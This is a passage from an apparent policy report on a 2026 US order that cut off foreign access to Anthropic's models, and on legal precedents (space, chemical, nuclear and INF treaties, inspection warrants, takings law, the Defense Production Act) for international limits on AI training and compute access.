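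Anthropic's later tests supported its claim about the danger, since every model it tried, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

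On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. All the organisations were American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also refused harmless requests more often.

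| Period in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | The public, worldwide | A small group of Glasswing partners |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | Approved US organisations, including their foreign staff |
| From 1 July | The public, worldwide | Approved US organisations, with talks under way on foreign partners |

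### How other governments responded

The EU lost the access to Mythos that it had spent weeks negotiating because of the order. Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* reports that Al Carns, a former British armed forces minister, said British hospitals had been piloting the model. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, was milder, saying that nobody had done anything wrong, but that it would be wrong to accept the situation without learning from it and diversifying (Fortune, 2026).

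Several governments wanted alternatives to American AI, but they did not break with Washington. The EU joined Pax Silica while the order was still in force (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). After the order ended, a Commission spokesperson said the EU hoped to intensify its talks with Anthropic and already had access to an OpenAI model for cybersecurity. An official from the United Arab Emirates asked that trusted partners help design such controls rather than have Washington impose them (Axios, *Trump puts allies on notice*, 2026).

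India asked for something closer to a guarantee. *India Hopeful on Continued AI Access After US Assurance* (Patel, 2026) reports that Indian officials at the Pax Silica summit warned that sudden restrictions could disrupt AI systems already in use. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's technology ministry, then announced that the United States had promised not to cut off access after providing it. When Deccan Chronicle published the news in *US Assures India AI Access Won't Be Cut Off*, Fable 5 had been offline worldwide for almost two weeks.

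A State Department representative told The National that American dominance in technology was compatible with protecting critical technologies, and that Pax Silica rested on that understanding. An ally could reasonably conclude that the promise of access had always come second to those goals.

### Control of release without ownership

The June order is evidence against the claim that a frightened government must take over its AI companies. The Commerce Department sent one letter, without buying shares or seizing chips, and a company that investors had valued at $965 billion in May (Fortune, 2026) withdrew its best product the same night.

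The government also influenced OpenAI with only a request. OpenAI first released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners whose identities it had shared with the government. The company called this a "short-term step" towards a wider release, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). An executive order of 2 June had asked developers to let the government examine new models for up to 30 days before release. The scheme was voluntary, and the order ruled out compulsory licensing. But Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told Congress in July that companies now knew the bureau had "tools" available if they did not take part (S&P Global, 2026).

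The administration was already fighting Anthropic before the June order. The Pentagon had fallen out with the company over its refusal to lift restrictions on using its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, the Pentagon named it a "supply chain risk", a label no American company had received before, and Anthropic sued. When the June order came, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it as further proof that the Pentagon had been right to break with the company. But hostility to Anthropic does not explain why the government delayed OpenAI's models, so fear of hacking was probably part of the motive.

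The Pentagon dispute also shows a limit to this kind of power. The government could stop Anthropic from selling and refuse to buy from it, but neither step would make the company supply something against its will. A guarantee of access might require the government to compel supply, perhaps through priority orders under the Defense Production Act.

Guaranteeing limits would require control over training, but the June order mainly controlled release. Chatham House points out that blocking a model just before its release does not slow frontier development. Anthropic's chips could have been training a successor while Fable 5 was offline. AI Frontiers thought that a long ban would in practice stop the company from developing new models, because many of its researchers are foreign. China could hardly rely on that, since Anthropic might replace them with Americans.

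In one respect, limits on training should be easier to enforce than limits on access to a model. The R Street Institute argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint and inspectors can track goods by serial number. Chips fit that description much better than a model's answers sent over the internet.

The order's legal basis was also doubtful. One of the two provisions Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, but the order covered foreigners of every nationality. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export. Mayer Brown notes that in three opinions published between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department took the opposite view of remote software. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which would have been unnecessary if the law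 already covered it. Harvard Law Review adds that a person using Fable 5 never sees its weights or code, so it is hard to say that Anthropic has released the technology to them.

Commerce could reply that a foreign company might copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers. That risk is real, and Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. But under export law, giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export, even though skilled engineers can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it. Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter to Lutnick, called the order a significant new use of export powers that raised important questions for the whole industry.

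A customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada challenged the order in court on 23 June, and Lutnick lifted it a week later. Anthropic had complied without waiting for a judge. It faced criminal penalties if it refused, and Fortune suggests that open hostility with the administration could have obstructed its plans to go public. A government can therefore get a company to comply quickly on weak legal grounds. A ten-year treaty built on such grounds would be riskier, because some company would have the time and motive to sue.

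The strength of this evidence against a future takeover depends on how frightened the government was. An official quoted by Transformer expected the lockdown to last only until the government had strengthened its own cybersecurity, perhaps a few weeks. A president who believed that a company was about to build superintelligence would have far more to fear. RUSI also notes that Trump has spoken favourably of government stakes in AI companies, after the government bought 10% of the chipmaker Intel. Government control by letter may eventually lead to government ownership.

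### Access that ended overnight

Foreign customers' contracts with Anthropic for Fable 5 gave them no claim against the US government. A binding guarantee of access might not have stopped Lutnick from sending the letter, but it would have given Canada or the EU a breach to complain about and perhaps a right to reparation. Pax Silica gives its members only a promise that Washington will try, and Canada is not a member.

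The damage was still fairly small. A week into the ban, AI Frontiers argued that Europe could manage without Fable 5 because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was comparable and still available. European governments had also not yet built leading American models into their essential services. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* says Chinese models reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does. Competition between developers therefore provided some of the security a treaty would have offered.

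That security has gaps. Chinese models are not expected to match Mythos 5 soon, and an organisation defending a power grid may need the best model available because its attackers might have something close to it. Competition would also have helped much less if the order had covered every American developer. US control over the most capable models still worried allies when NATO met in July. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* that only a few countries, including Britain, had at first been allowed even to evaluate Mythos.

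Access can also fail without a security scare, because there are too few chips. In March 2026 Anthropic tightened its limits on paying users at peak hours because it lacked capacity. The US government was also short of compute, which prompted a letter OpenAI wrote in May. A government that cannot find enough compute for its own agencies will be tempted to take some from customers abroad, and a non-binding declaration does not legally prevent it from doing so.

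The companies offered weak protection against their own government. Anthropic objected in public and kept negotiating, which was valuable to its foreign users. But it did not keep the models running while a court considered the order, and it is hard to see how any company could have done so under threat of prosecution. Microsoft's promise to litigate offers some protection, but a customer could still spend months without a service during the case.

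The investors' argument also looks weaker after June. Investors may dislike a treaty that gives foreigners a claim on a data centre, but they also dislike a government that can withdraw a company's main product without warning. Chatham House says the policy's unpredictability is bad for investors. Spencer Fane advises businesses to cover sudden government-ordered shutdowns in their contracts and to decide in advance who bears the cost. Tom's Hardware reported that some companies were already signing backup contracts for open-weight models from outside the United States. Investors might be less worried by a clear obligation to foreign customers than by a government power with no stated limits.

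### Why the order lasted only 18 days

On 19 June, AI Frontiers correctly predicted that access would probably return, because a lasting ban would do too much harm to an American company. The heads of American technology companies had lobbied the administration to restore the models, and Rozenshtein thought the government itself wanted a quick settlement to avoid shaking confidence in the industry. This is the best evidence for the fourth camp, because commercial pressure restored access in 18 days, faster than any international tribunal would have.

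But American interests appear to have mattered most. American organisations got Mythos 5 back first, while foreign partners were still waiting in July. According to RUSI, European leaders did not discuss the order when they met Trump and Anthropic's chief executive at the G7 summit in June. There is no sign that any ally threatened to withhold chips or machines. Mutual dependence may have influenced the decision, but the episode is not evidence that it works.

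The settlement was also between Anthropic and the US government alone. Anthropic promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with officials on standards for present and future releases. The exact terms are secret. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane observes that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and provides for no notice, hearing or appeal. Foreign customers would lose the model again if Lutnick decided that Anthropic had broken its promises, and they would have no say in that decision.

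A second order might also last longer. In June, American customers lost Fable 5 along with everyone else and had reason to want it back. If Anthropic learns to verify nationality, it could comply with a second order by cutting off only foreigners. American customers would keep the model, and the administration would face less pressure at home to restore access abroad.

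## Can a state hold private owners to limits agreed with a foreign power?

In June 2026, the Commerce Department cut off foreigners' access to Fable 5 with a single letter. Keeping a promise to China about AI training would require more of American law, which would have to bind companies for years, withstand their lawsuits and give foreign inspectors access. Governments have made this kind of promise about privately owned satellites, chemical plants, nuclear reactors and a missile factory. They have mostly kept it, though the owners had less to lose than an AI company would.

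### Who answers for a company in space

In June 1962 the Soviet Union proposed a United Nations declaration under which only states could operate in space. The United States wanted to allow companies too. AT&T put its own communications satellite, Telstar, into orbit the following month, and in August Congress created Comsat. The Soviet Union could reasonably worry that an American company would do something in orbit that the US government had promised not to do, and that the government would then deny responsibility.

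The compromise allowed companies to operate in space if a government took responsibility for them. The General Assembly adopted it in a declaration in December 1963, and a United Nations working group accepted similar wording for a binding treaty in August 1966. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes each state responsible for its "national activities" in space, whether a government agency or a company carries them out. A company's activities require "authorization and continuing supervision" by the appropriate state. When countries operate through an international organisation, both the organisation and its members are responsible. Under a similar rule for AI, the members of a jointly owned project could not avoid responsibility for a breach by blaming the project.

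Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty is stricter than ordinary international law, under which a state is generally responsible for a company's conduct only if it directed the company or failed in its own duty to control it. Many lawyers read Article VI as treating a company's conduct as the state's own. If an AI treaty copied that rule, the United States would be in breach as soon as SpaceXAI exceeded the training ceiling, and China would not need to prove that American regulators had been negligent. That would give Washington a strong reason to regulate carefully.

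The rule has not held private ownership back. SpaceX now owns most of the working satellites in orbit, and American companies need federal licences to launch a rocket or transmit from a satellite. But a company can still evade regulators. In January 2018 the start-up Swarm Technologies launched four tiny satellites on an Indian rocket, although the US Federal Communications Commission had turned down its application because the satellites might be too small to track. Swarm paid $900,000 in a settlement, long after the satellites had reached orbit. Although a fine after the event is tolerable for four small satellites, it would be a poor remedy for a forbidden training run, so a government that accepted this kind of responsibility for AI would want to stop the run before it finished.

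The Outer Space Treaty also gives countries no general right to inspect one another's satellites. The best precedents for allowing foreign inspectors onto private property involve sites on Earth.

### Inspectors in chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, covers a technology that companies largely own. Manufacturers use thiodiglycol in inks and dyes, for example, but it can be turned into mustard gas in one step. Companies that handle more than a set amount of such chemicals declare it to their government every year. The government passes the declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which sends inspectors to check them.

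The thresholds and time limits below come from the *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook*, a guide for American companies from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The worldwide counts come from the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

| Class of chemical | Annual amount that exposes a plant to inspection | Longest routine inspection | Inspections in 2025 |
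|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: warfare agents and their closest precursors | Over 100 grams | Varies by plant | 11 |
| Schedule 2: other precursors with limited commercial use | Over 10 kilograms to 10 tonnes, depending on the chemical | 96 hours | 49 |
| Schedule 3: chemicals that industry makes in bulk | Over 200 tonnes | 24 hours | 10 |
| Other organic chemicals | Over 200 tonnes | 24 hours | 130 |

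The United States took three years after ratifying the Chemical Weapons Convention to open its commercial plants to inspectors. The Senate approved the treaty in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, seven more than it needed, and attached 28 conditions, according to the Arms Control Association's *Summary of the Senate Resolution of Ratification*. According to Vote Smart's summary, one condition affirmed that the US Constitution prevails over the treaty. Another barred chemical samples from leaving the country for analysis. The treaty forbids reservations to its main text, but the White House told Congress that the United States had informed the other members that the Senate kept the right to make them. Congress passed the law needed to carry out the treaty in October 1998, the Commerce Department issued its rules at the end of 1999, and inspectors first entered an American commercial plant in May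 2000.

An American owner may refuse an inspection "for any reason or no reason", according to the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*. The government must then get a warrant, but for a routine inspection it needs only an administrative one, which requires no suspicion of wrongdoing. The judge must issue it promptly if the government shows, among other things, that the plant is subject to routine inspection and that the inspectors chose it by the treaty's procedures. The owner normally has no chance to argue against the warrant. Anyone who then wilfully keeps the inspectors out breaks the law.

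The treaty also lets one member accuse another of cheating and demand a "challenge inspection" of any site, declared or not. If the American owner refuses, the government needs a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause to believe someone has broken the law. The Department of Justice's *Fourth Amendment Issues Raised by Chemical Weapons* (1996) explained that without enough evidence for a warrant, the inspection would not go ahead, but the United States would still be complying with the treaty, which allows a government to take account of its constitution when granting access. The president may also refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. No country asked for a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, so nobody knows how these rules would work in a serious dispute.

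Trade secrets get extensive protection. Inspectors may not see a company's financial, pricing, research or patent data unless the treaty requires it. An FBI agent accompanies every inspection team. The Bureau of Industry and Security advises companies to cover sensitive equipment, plan the inspectors' route around it and log off their computers. If an inspector leaks a secret, the company can sue the US government for compensation. The government must then try to recover the money, and the US Code provides for sanctions of at least ten years against the person responsible.

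The Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *BIS Hosts Ceremony Marking Completion of 100 Industry Inspections* (2008) that none of the 100 inspections had led to a reported loss of confidential information. The bureau was praising its own work, and a company might never discover a careful theft, but the record is still encouraging.

The inspections are also cheap. The OPCW pays its inspectors from its members' contributions, the host government pays for the escorts, and the company bears its own costs. The Department of Commerce's *Supporting Statement for Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration and Report Handbook and Forms* covers 21 American inspections, which on average cost the company $11,928 and the government $24,731. The company figure may be too low, because the department also estimates that an inspection takes 577 hours of a company's time. At the hourly rate the department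 uses, that would cost about $32,600, which is still a trivial sum for most chemical manufacturers.

The OPCW met its target of 200 industry inspections in 2025, across 39 countries. It planned 210 for 2026 but warned that travel costs, insecurity and restrictions in some countries might prevent it from completing them.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's worst failure of disclosure involved a state's own weapons programme. Syria joined the convention in 2013, and OPCW officials have since identified 26 problems with its declarations, of which 19 were still unresolved in March 2026. More than 100 sites may have played a part in the programme. In January 2026 inspectors visited a Syrian military base to examine 75 undeclared cylinders, but learned that someone had removed them a month earlier and reportedly destroyed them at a scrapyard. Syria's new government is investigating. The case gives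 no reason to think that nationalising data centres would make them easier to verify.

### Reactors open to the International Atomic Energy Agency

Civilian nuclear power is a closer parallel in one respect, because an American company cannot run a reactor without a federal licence. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires countries without nuclear weapons to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they are not diverting nuclear material to bombs. The United States, which has nuclear weapons, is exempt. During the negotiations, West Germany, Japan and others complained that inspections would burden their nuclear industries and expose their secrets, while American competitors would not face them. In December 1967, President Johnson offered to accept inspections in the United States too, except at sites of direct importance to national security.

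The agreement took effect in 1980. The US government gives the IAEA a list of eligible sites, including privately owned power reactors and fuel plants, and the agency chooses which to inspect. Its inspectors check fuel records, count fuel assemblies and use seals and cameras to detect any movement of fuel between visits. The agency pays for its inspectors, and the operator ordinarily pays the costs of hosting them. The government can ask the agency to examine particularly sensitive design information at the site, so that no copy leaves the building. AI companies might want a similar rule for their training code.

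A reactor operator has less freedom to refuse inspection than the owner of a chemical plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules require licensed operators to keep the records the agency needs and admit its inspectors. An operator that refused would risk losing its licence, without which the reactor is worth very little.

The arrangement has caused few disputes, but it has never had to restrain anyone. The United States may legally make nuclear weapons elsewhere, so the IAEA learns little by confirming that a power company has not diverted its fuel. The agency has limited funds and has inspected only a few of the eligible sites at a time. Johnson's offer showed allies that American companies would share some of their burden. China would be asking for much more, because inspections under a training ceiling would have to show that the United States was obeying the treaty's central rule.

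### Soviet inspectors in Utah

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and allowed each side to keep inspectors at one of the other's missile factories around the clock. These inspectors were officials of the rival power, whereas those at chemical plants and reactors work for international organisations. The Soviet Union chose a plant in Magna, Utah, belonging to the Hercules Corporation, which had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II missile. It became the only American defence plant ever to come under continuous Soviet inspection, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections*, part of a history of the American inspection agency.

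The first 22 inspectors arrived on 2 July 1988. They could patrol a two-mile fence around the 185-acre site and watch all 400 to 500 vehicles that left each week. They could also inspect any vehicle carrying a missile stage or declared cargo longer than 3.68 metres and wider than 1.02 metres. American escorts always accompanied them. Because the inspectors worked at the gate, Hercules could keep making other rocket motors inside without showing them how.

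According to the Federation of American Scientists history, the US government built apartments for the Soviet inspectors, with a swimming pool and a tennis court, and the Soviet Union paid the $1.6 million bill. American inspectors lived on similar terms outside a factory at Votkinsk, in Russia. Each government knew that if it made life hard for the other's inspectors, its own could be treated the same way.

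The head of the American agency praised Hercules for its cooperation after what the history calls a "difficult start". The company had to train all its employees in security and the terms of the treaty. Weekly meetings settled minor problems at Magna, and the two governments agreed on detailed procedures in December 1989. The most serious dispute was at Votkinsk, a Soviet state factory that made the permitted SS-25 missile. The SS-25 was hard to distinguish from the banned SS-20 without looking inside the container, and the two sides quarrelled over the X-ray machine the Americans had brought for this purpose.

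Magna shows that a private American company can operate for years with a rival state's inspectors at its gate. But Hercules had stopped making Pershing motors in June 1987, before the treaty was signed, and much of its remaining work was for the government. It was therefore giving up a product it no longer made, and cooperating protected its government contracts.

### Chinese inspectors in Indiana

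Suppose the United States and China agree on a ceiling on AI training, and Chinese inspectors bring monitoring equipment, against the wishes of Amazon and Anthropic, to the New Carlisle site where Anthropic trains models on Amazon's chips.

A treaty alone might not oblige a company such as Amazon to admit inspectors under American law, because of *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). The International Court of Justice had ruled that the United States violated the rights of 51 Mexicans, including José Medellín, who was on death row in Texas, by failing to tell them that they could contact their consulate. It ordered American courts to review their cases, and President George W. Bush told state courts to comply. The Supreme Court held that neither the ruling nor the president's instruction bound Texas, because the treaties behind them were not domestic law by themselves and Congress had passed no statute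 to give them effect. Texas executed Medellín that August, which put the United States in breach of its international obligations.

Congress would therefore need to pass a statute before inspections began. Some treaties take effect as domestic law without one, but lawyers generally agree that a treaty cannot create crimes or authorise spending by itself, and this one would need both penalties and a budget. The president might do better to seek an agreement that both houses of Congress approve by ordinary legislation, because a single bill could approve the agreement and give the government the power to carry it out. China could insist that no limits apply to its companies until the bill becomes law.

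Even with a statute in place, Amazon could demand a warrant. The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes, and the Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that a treaty cannot override constitutional rights. Koplow argued in *Arms Control Inspection* (1988) that the government could carry out some treaty inspections only with a warrant and others not at all. The Federalist Society's *The Chemical Weapons Treaty is Unconstitutional* (1997), testimony more hostile to inspections, described the treaty's verification procedures as the most intrusive in any arms control treaty. American chemical plants have nevertheless received inspectors for a quarter of a century.

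For a declared data centre, an administrative warrant would probably be enough. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court required workplace safety inspectors to get warrants, but said that a neutral inspection plan could justify one without evidence of a violation. The government can sometimes inspect a "closely regulated" industry without a warrant. In 1996 the Department of Justice argued that chemical manufacturers had a reduced expectation of privacy because environmental and safety laws already regulated them heavily. Data centres have no comparable history of regulation. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the court refused to treat hotels as closely regulated and noted that it had recognised only four such industries, including mining and gun dealing.

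A warrant also suits a visit better than permanent monitoring. Warrants under the chemical statute must state the latest date the inspection can end, whereas monitoring a training ceiling requires equipment that works every day. The chemical treaty allows permanent instruments at some Schedule 1 plants. The Department of Commerce says the government would need either the American owner's consent or a warrant to install them, but the OPCW has never installed any at a commercial plant of this kind.

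Congress could reduce the problem by following the reactor model and making permanent monitoring a condition of a licence to run a large data centre. The chemical statute rejected a similar approach by forbidding the government to require anyone to waive a constitutional right as a condition of a federal contract or benefit. Congress could choose differently for AI, but a court would still ask whether the condition was reasonable and closely related to the danger.

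An undeclared data centre would be harder to search. China might suspect that one exists because of a spy's report, but refuse to show the report to an American judge. Under rules like those for chemical plants, the search might then never happen, and the United States would have broken no promise. Congress could narrow this gap by defining inspectable sites using a feature measurable from outside, such as an electricity supply above ten megawatts. A judge could then issue an administrative warrant for any building above that level without evidence that its owner was cheating.

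### What the government would have to pay

Once the inspectors were inside, Amazon might demand compensation under the Fifth Amendment, because physical access can count as a taking of property. California used to let union organisers enter farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that this rule took the farmers' right to exclude people from their land. The Court added that the government can generally require access for health and safety inspections as a condition of a licence or permit.

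The licence that helps with the search problem would therefore help here too. Amazon could reply that officers of a foreign power are not ordinary safety inspectors, and no court has decided the point. If Amazon won, the compensation owed for access would probably be small. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982), the Supreme Court found a taking when New York law forced a landlord to accept cable television equipment on the roof, but the state's standard compensation was one dollar. Fair rent for a few rooms and space for monitoring devices would be higher, but still negligible compared with the cost of the data centre.

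The government could owe far more for disclosing Anthropic's secrets. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) concerned research data that the pesticide maker Monsanto had given the government to sell its products. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, and that Monsanto's claim depended on the legal protection in force when the company submitted the data. From 1972 to 1978 the law guaranteed confidentiality, so disclosing data submitted in those years could be a taking. From 1978 companies had legal notice that the government might use and disclose their data, so Monsanto had no such claim for anything it submitted after that.

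Whether Anthropic is owed compensation could therefore depend on the order of events. If Congress warned developers that Chinese auditors would see their code, and Anthropic then applied for a training licence, its claim would be weak, like Monsanto's claim over data it submitted after 1978. Its claim would be much stronger if it had already shown the code to American officials under a promise of secrecy and they then passed it to China. The government could reduce the risk of owing compensation by settling the treaty's disclosure rules before it collects developers' secrets.

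Anthropic could also cite *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). The government had required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop as a condition of selling the rest, and cited Monsanto's case in its defence. The Supreme Court replied that permission to sell a dangerous pesticide is a special benefit, whereas selling raisins is not. Anthropic would argue that its products are closer to raisins than to pesticide. A government that had just signed a treaty to prevent a catastrophe could easily argue the opposite, and a judge would probably agree with the government.

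The ceiling would do the most economic damage but might produce the least compensation. Since *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), when a rule restricts how owners use their property without taking it, courts have usually weighed the size of the loss, what the owner could reasonably have expected and the nature of the rule. In that case, the owners of Grand Central Terminal failed to win compensation for a ban on building a tower above it. Amazon would find it hard to challenge a ceiling that left New Carlisle free to sell inference, but would have a better chance if the ceiling made the chips almost worthless.

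These claims would not normally stop the inspections, because the usual remedy for a taking is money. Congress could handle the claims as it did in the chemical statute, which requires a company to notify the government a year before suing in the Court of Federal Claims. The government uses that year to seek redress from those responsible. If the company then produces initial evidence that an inspector took its secrets, the government has to disprove the claim. The US Treasury might have to pay a great deal, but the commitment to China would remain in force.

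### What the president can do alone

A president facing years of lawsuits might want to end them by agreement with China. The Supreme Court allowed a similar arrangement with Iran in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), partly because Congress had long accepted that presidents settle claims against foreign governments. Dames & Moore, an American engineering company, was suing Iran for about $3.4 million over studies for a nuclear power plant. To free the American hostages in Tehran, the US government had agreed to end such lawsuits and send the claims to a new tribunal in The Hague.

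If a Chinese inspector stole Anthropic's code and a Chinese company used it, the president might therefore be able to move Anthropic's lawsuit to a joint US-Chinese tribunal. The president would find it much harder to extinguish a claim that the US government itself had taken Anthropic's property. In *Dames & Moore*, the Supreme Court left the company in that case free to bring such a claim. In *Medellín*, the court also described the president's power to settle claims as narrow and based on a long-standing, specific practice, so the president could not use it as a general power to order Amazon to admit inspectors.

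Seizing the data centre without Congress would be no easier. During the Korean War, President Truman took control of most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952) the Supreme Court made the government return them. Existing emergency statutes might give a president more authority today, but lawyers would dispute how far they reach. A takeover would also require compensation for the whole site instead of a few rooms. If Congress is willing to legislate, it can authorise inspections at much lower cost, so the constitutional obstacles are a poor reason to prefer public ownership.

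### Where data centres differ

Chemical plants, like data centres, can be used for both permitted and forbidden purposes. Of the OPCW's 200 industry inspections in 2025, 130 were at plants that made ordinary organic chemicals, which the treaty covers because their equipment could also be used to make chemical weapons. But a company that converted such a plant to weapons production would need particular ingredients and would leave traces. In November 2025, inspectors in Syria took samples that still showed signs of nerve agents, nearly a year after the fall of the regime that had hidden them. Chips carry no such residue of past work. A forbidden training run produces a file, which someone could carry in a pocket through a gate like the one at Magna or send out by cable.

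The inspectors in Indiana would therefore have to monitor the computing itself, whereas companies protect their secrets from chemical inspectors by logging off their computers. Harack, Trager and colleagues judged in *Verification for International AI Governance* that countries could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort.

General-purpose chips also make the usual exemption for national security much more dangerous. The US government can keep foreign inspectors out of sensitive chemical and nuclear sites without undermining the rules for ordinary industry, but a cloud company might serve a bank and an intelligence agency from the same data centre. If one military customer were enough to exempt the building, both governments could exempt much of their frontier compute from inspection by signing a few contracts. The treaty would have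 to require both governments to keep secret government work in separate facilities of limited size.

Chemistry also changes slowly enough for the law to keep up. The convention's members first changed its lists of chemicals in 2019, more than two decades after it took effect. By contrast, Scher and colleagues warn that better algorithms and data quickly increase what an AI model can do with a given amount of computing. If those improvements halved the computing needed for a given ability each year, then after five years a training run at their ceiling of 10^24 operations would produce a model that once needed 3.2 × 10^25. To keep ability constant, the ceiling would have to fall to about 3 × 10^22, and each reduction could bring new claims from owners.

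The treaty could let an international body adjust the ceiling, but its decisions might not bind American companies. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a federal appeals court considered limits that the members of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty protecting the ozone layer, had agreed on after the United States joined. The court held that these limits were not law that American courts could enforce. Congress would have to authorise an American regulator to turn each new ceiling into a domestic rule. It would also have to require the regulator to act quickly, or the United States could break its promise by missing a deadline.

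Perhaps the largest difference between the chemical and AI industries is what the owners stand to lose. The Department of Justice reported in 1996 that the chemical industry strongly supported the chemical weapons treaty. Chemical companies did not sell nerve gas, and inspectors mostly left their research alone. At an AI company, inspectors may need to see the research itself, and the limits would forbid the next model, which investors have already funded. Amazon and Anthropic would have strong reasons to contest the statute, the warrants and each change in the compute ceiling.

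The chemical industry also had a commercial reason to cooperate. The Department of Commerce warns that if the United States fell out of compliance, trade restrictions could shut American companies out of the international chemicals market, which would cost them far more than the paperwork. An AI treaty could give companies a similar reason by allowing chip sales and cloud services only among countries that accept inspections. Amazon, for example, could then lose foreign customers if it kept inspectors out.

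## Can a state promise a foreign power access to its companies' compute?

To keep a promise of access, the US government would have to make companies supply foreign customers during a compute shortage. It has more experience stopping sales, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026, than forcing them.

Suppose the United States promises Japan a tenth of the capacity of a one-gigawatt data centre in Indiana for ten years. That is 100 megawatts, or about 80,000 H100 equivalents at the same compute per megawatt as the New Carlisle data centre. An American cloud company owns the site and has sold the other 900 megawatts to private customers.

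### Moving an ally up the queue

In the United States, the obvious tool is the Defense Production Act, which lets the government decide whose order a company fills first. Congress let the act's power to requisition property expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, although some writers cite the act as authority for a takeover.

Under the Commerce Department's rules, an official attaches a rating to an order. The company must normally accept the order and fill it before any unrated one, even if existing customers have to wait. The most urgent defence programmes get a "DX" rating, which takes priority over the ordinary "DO" rating. The company may not charge more than it would for a comparable unrated order. Other customers cannot claim damages for anything the company did to comply.

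Japan could benefit because the act's definition of national defence includes military and critical infrastructure assistance to foreign nations. Before using the act to control general civilian supplies, the president must find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government could not otherwise meet its defence needs without causing real hardship in the civilian market. Dodge (2024), in *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act*, argues that a shortage of AI chips could justify these findings, and points out that the government used the same power during the 2022 baby formula shortage. Dodge was writing about an American public cloud, so applying the argument to Japan would stretch it further.

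Allies can already ask for priority from American suppliers. The Pentagon has signed security-of-supply arrangements with about 18 countries, including Japan, Britain, South Korea and India. If an American supplier is too slow, the ally's defence ministry can ask the Pentagon to support a priority rating for its order. In return, the ally helps the Pentagon with suppliers in the ally's country, often through a voluntary code of conduct for companies.

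These arrangements are not legally binding, and the Pentagon can turn a request down. They are also meant for defence supplies such as aircraft parts. The Japanese navy could probably use one to get compute for its sonar, but a Japanese hospital would struggle to do the same.

### A power that keeps expiring

Most of the Defense Production Act will expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it. The deadline was 30 September until Congress extended it by ten weeks in a stopgap spending law (Congressional Record, 2026). GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the law passed by 90 votes to 6 in the Senate and 370 to 48 in the House. The act has lapsed before, from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included the Gulf War, and again in October and November 2025.

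A few provisions, including the protection against damages claims, never expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*. If the others lapsed, a cloud company could still defend itself against claims for having put Japan first, but the government could not order it to do so again.

A bill in the House would extend the act to September 2031. A committee approved it by 41 votes to 0 in April, but no senator had introduced a matching bill by mid-August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The bill would also allow priority orders only in response to a national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency that the US government had declared. An ordinary shortage of chips would no longer be enough, and neither would a crisis that affected only Japan. Presidents declare national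 emergencies readily, though, so the new requirement might not be much of an obstacle.

A ten-year promise therefore needs a statute of its own that lasts as long as the promise. Congress has passed one before, for oil.

### Buying computing and reselling it

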